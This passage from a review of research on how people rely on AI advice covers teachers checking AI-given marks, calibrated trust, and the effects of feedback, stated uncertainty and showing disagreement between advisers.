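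The best evidence that attitudes and behaviour can differ comes from an experiment that measured both in the same people. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. A list showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct. For some teachers four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8, and for others only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. Half of the teachers thought the mark came from a colleague and half from an AI.

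A teacher who left the mark at 5 would be three points from the fair mark, whether the 5 was too harsh or too generous. When it was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, region and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.38-point average. When the 5 was too generous, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI.

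The teachers did not treat the AI's mark as final, and on average they removed about half of its error. But they removed less than when they thought a colleague had made the same mistake, and the student would have been worse off as a result. When asked directly, the same teachers were lukewarm about AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged 0.03 on whether AI can grade fairly and −1.33 on whether letting it grade is ethically acceptable. Many wrote that a machine would have no information about a pupil's illness or family troubles.

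It is not clear why the label mattered only for the harsh mark. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how able and how responsible the teachers thought the AI was. But in their study, teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both cases, and they gave these ratings after grading the work. Perhaps teachers expect a machine to be strict, so a low mark from one looks less like a mistake.

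### Why the results differ

A person's response depends heavily on whether they already have an answer of their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered visual puzzles before seeing an AI's answers. When the two answers differed, people switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time if they had the lowest confidence in their own, and 35.9% of the time if they had the highest. The analysis covered only 27 people, but its results fit those of the larger experiments. Few people have a firm opinion about the colour of a cartoon turtle, so participants answering the questions about films had little of their own to weigh against the AI's answers. The participants who distrusted Dietvorst's statistical model could use their own predictions instead.

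Seeing a machine make mistakes can help people spot its errors, or it can just make them trust the machine less. Dietvorst's participants saw the model err and abandoned it, although its forecasts were still better. In the third of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who learned after each puzzle whether they had been right became better at rejecting the wrong answers in particular. The results may differ because people can check the answer to a puzzle. If you suspect that the ball does not cost 10 cents, you can add up the prices, but suspecting a model's forecasts about students doesn't help you identify which ones will turn out badly. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) similarly describes research in which people relied less on an AI when checking its answer took less effort than doing the task themselves.

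Expertise helps people resist wrong machine advice, but not by much. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public used AI labels to help them judge examples of tutoring. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that experts are often more averse to algorithms than other people are, which protects them from bad advice but also leads them to reject good advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), some of the strongest quiz teams ignored correct answers from the AI, some of the weakest accepted wrong ones, and middling teams struck the best balance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject AI advice they should have taken.

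*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) summarises research by Noah Castelo and colleagues in which people were more averse to algorithms on subjective tasks that seemed to need human insight. There is less evidence on how the stakes affect people's responses, because most experiments risk only small sums of money. The bail judges who overruled their algorithm were deciding whether to jail people, so high stakes alone do not make people obey a machine.

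Across these experiments, people usually did not question the machine when nothing prompted them to, but that does not mean they believed it was beyond question. A few cents or a firm opinion of their own was enough to make many of them reject its answer. They could also ignore it without penalty. Sub-postmasters who disbelieved Horizon's figures could not, and the figures were accepted over their judgement.

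### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability on the task warrants. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that people should be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They get this right when they follow correct advice or reject incorrect advice, and wrong when they reject correct advice or follow incorrect advice. The percentages here come from Shaw and Nave's first experiment and cover the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

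| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance (92.7%) | Under-reliance (7.3%) |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance (79.8%) | Correct self-reliance (20.2%) |

Someone who follows a machine as often as it is right can still do worse than someone who always follows it. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy, and a user follows it on a random 80% of them and gives the opposite answer on the rest. The user will be right on 68% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), whereas always following the machine would give 80%. Rejecting advice helps only if the person rejects wrong advice more often than right advice. A simple measure of how well people do this is the difference between the two percentages in the table's "follows" column, which is 13 points. Someone who could not tell good advice from bad would score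 zero.

#### Rewards and feedback

The largest improvement in these experiments came from combining rewards with feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people without rewards or feedback, and they followed slightly more of its correct ones. The gap between how often people followed correct answers and how often they followed wrong ones was 34.5 percentage points with rewards and feedback, and about 8 points without them.

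Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong, whereas 64.2% of them solved the one puzzle they had to do without it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. When Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without feedback, accuracy with AI improved by only five to seven percentage points. This suggests that feedback produced much of the improvement when people received both, although the tasks in the two studies were very different. In many real jobs, such as sentencing, people never get feedback on individual decisions.

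#### Answering first

Another idea is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This gives them an answer to compare with the machine's and preserves the disagreements that can help a hospital find the machine's errors. The experiment with visual puzzles cannot show how much this helps, because everyone in it answered first. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on "cognitive forcing" methods, which make people think before they can accept advice. These methods reduced over-reliance but took more effort.

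Hiding the machine's answer altogether deprives people of help when the machine is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested two kinds of help on questions where the AI's confidence was low. One group saw the AI's two most likely answers. They scored 17.4 percentage points higher than people working alone on questions the AI had got right, but not significantly higher on questions it had got wrong. Another group answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answer. They showed less sign of over-reliance, but scored 25.1 points lower than the first group on questions the AI had got right.

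#### Stated uncertainty

If a system reports its confidence, people could in principle follow it when it is confident and check it when it isn't, but the results have been mixed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews research in which hedged wording made people less likely to accept answers but no more accurate, which means they rejected good answers along with bad ones. In another experiment, displaying the AI's confidence did not improve decisions because the cases the AI was unsure about were also hard for people. People's acceptance of advice also depended more on how accurate they had seen the AI to be than on its stated confidence.

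However, the wording of a machine's advice can affect how people respond to it. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and showed them answers from an imaginary AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and answered the questions more accurately. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

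A general warning may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports an experiment in which 93% of people who had been warned that the AI could be wrong later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of people who had not been warned. But the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

Longer explanations can have the opposite effect to a warning. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations raised confidence in an AI's answers without making people better at telling which were correct. Adding written reasons to the AI labels for tutoring increased over-reliance.

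#### Showing disagreement

A single output can hide disagreement among reasonable analyses, so an obvious remedy is to show people several outputs. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 people, who made predictions such as whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone would want a second date. Their advisers were simple models from a Rashomon set, each exactly 70% accurate but often in disagreement about individual cases. People with three advisers predicted more accurately than people with one, but five advisers were no better than three. When the advisers agreed, people relied on them too much. The pressure to conform was lower when one model disagreed with the rest, but wide disagreement confused people.

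The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* had two AI advisers and treated disagreement between them as a reason to keep their answer. When the advisers disagreed, teams changed their answer only 45% of the time, even if one adviser was right. A second opinion can therefore entrench a mistake instead of exposing it. When one AI backed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

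Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from a single AI system, which combined an assessment of the car's photographs with one of its specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments behind it. When the assessments agreed, people who saw them were more likely to follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Showing disagreement between the assessments was meant to make people more cautious, but it made no difference to their decisions.

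The study's design explains part of this result. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, and participants could not have known this from the screen. Agreement is usually some evidence that an answer is right, so it was reasonable to give it weight. It is harder to explain why the same people gave no weight to disagreement. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict means for the system's reliability, but they have not yet tested either change.
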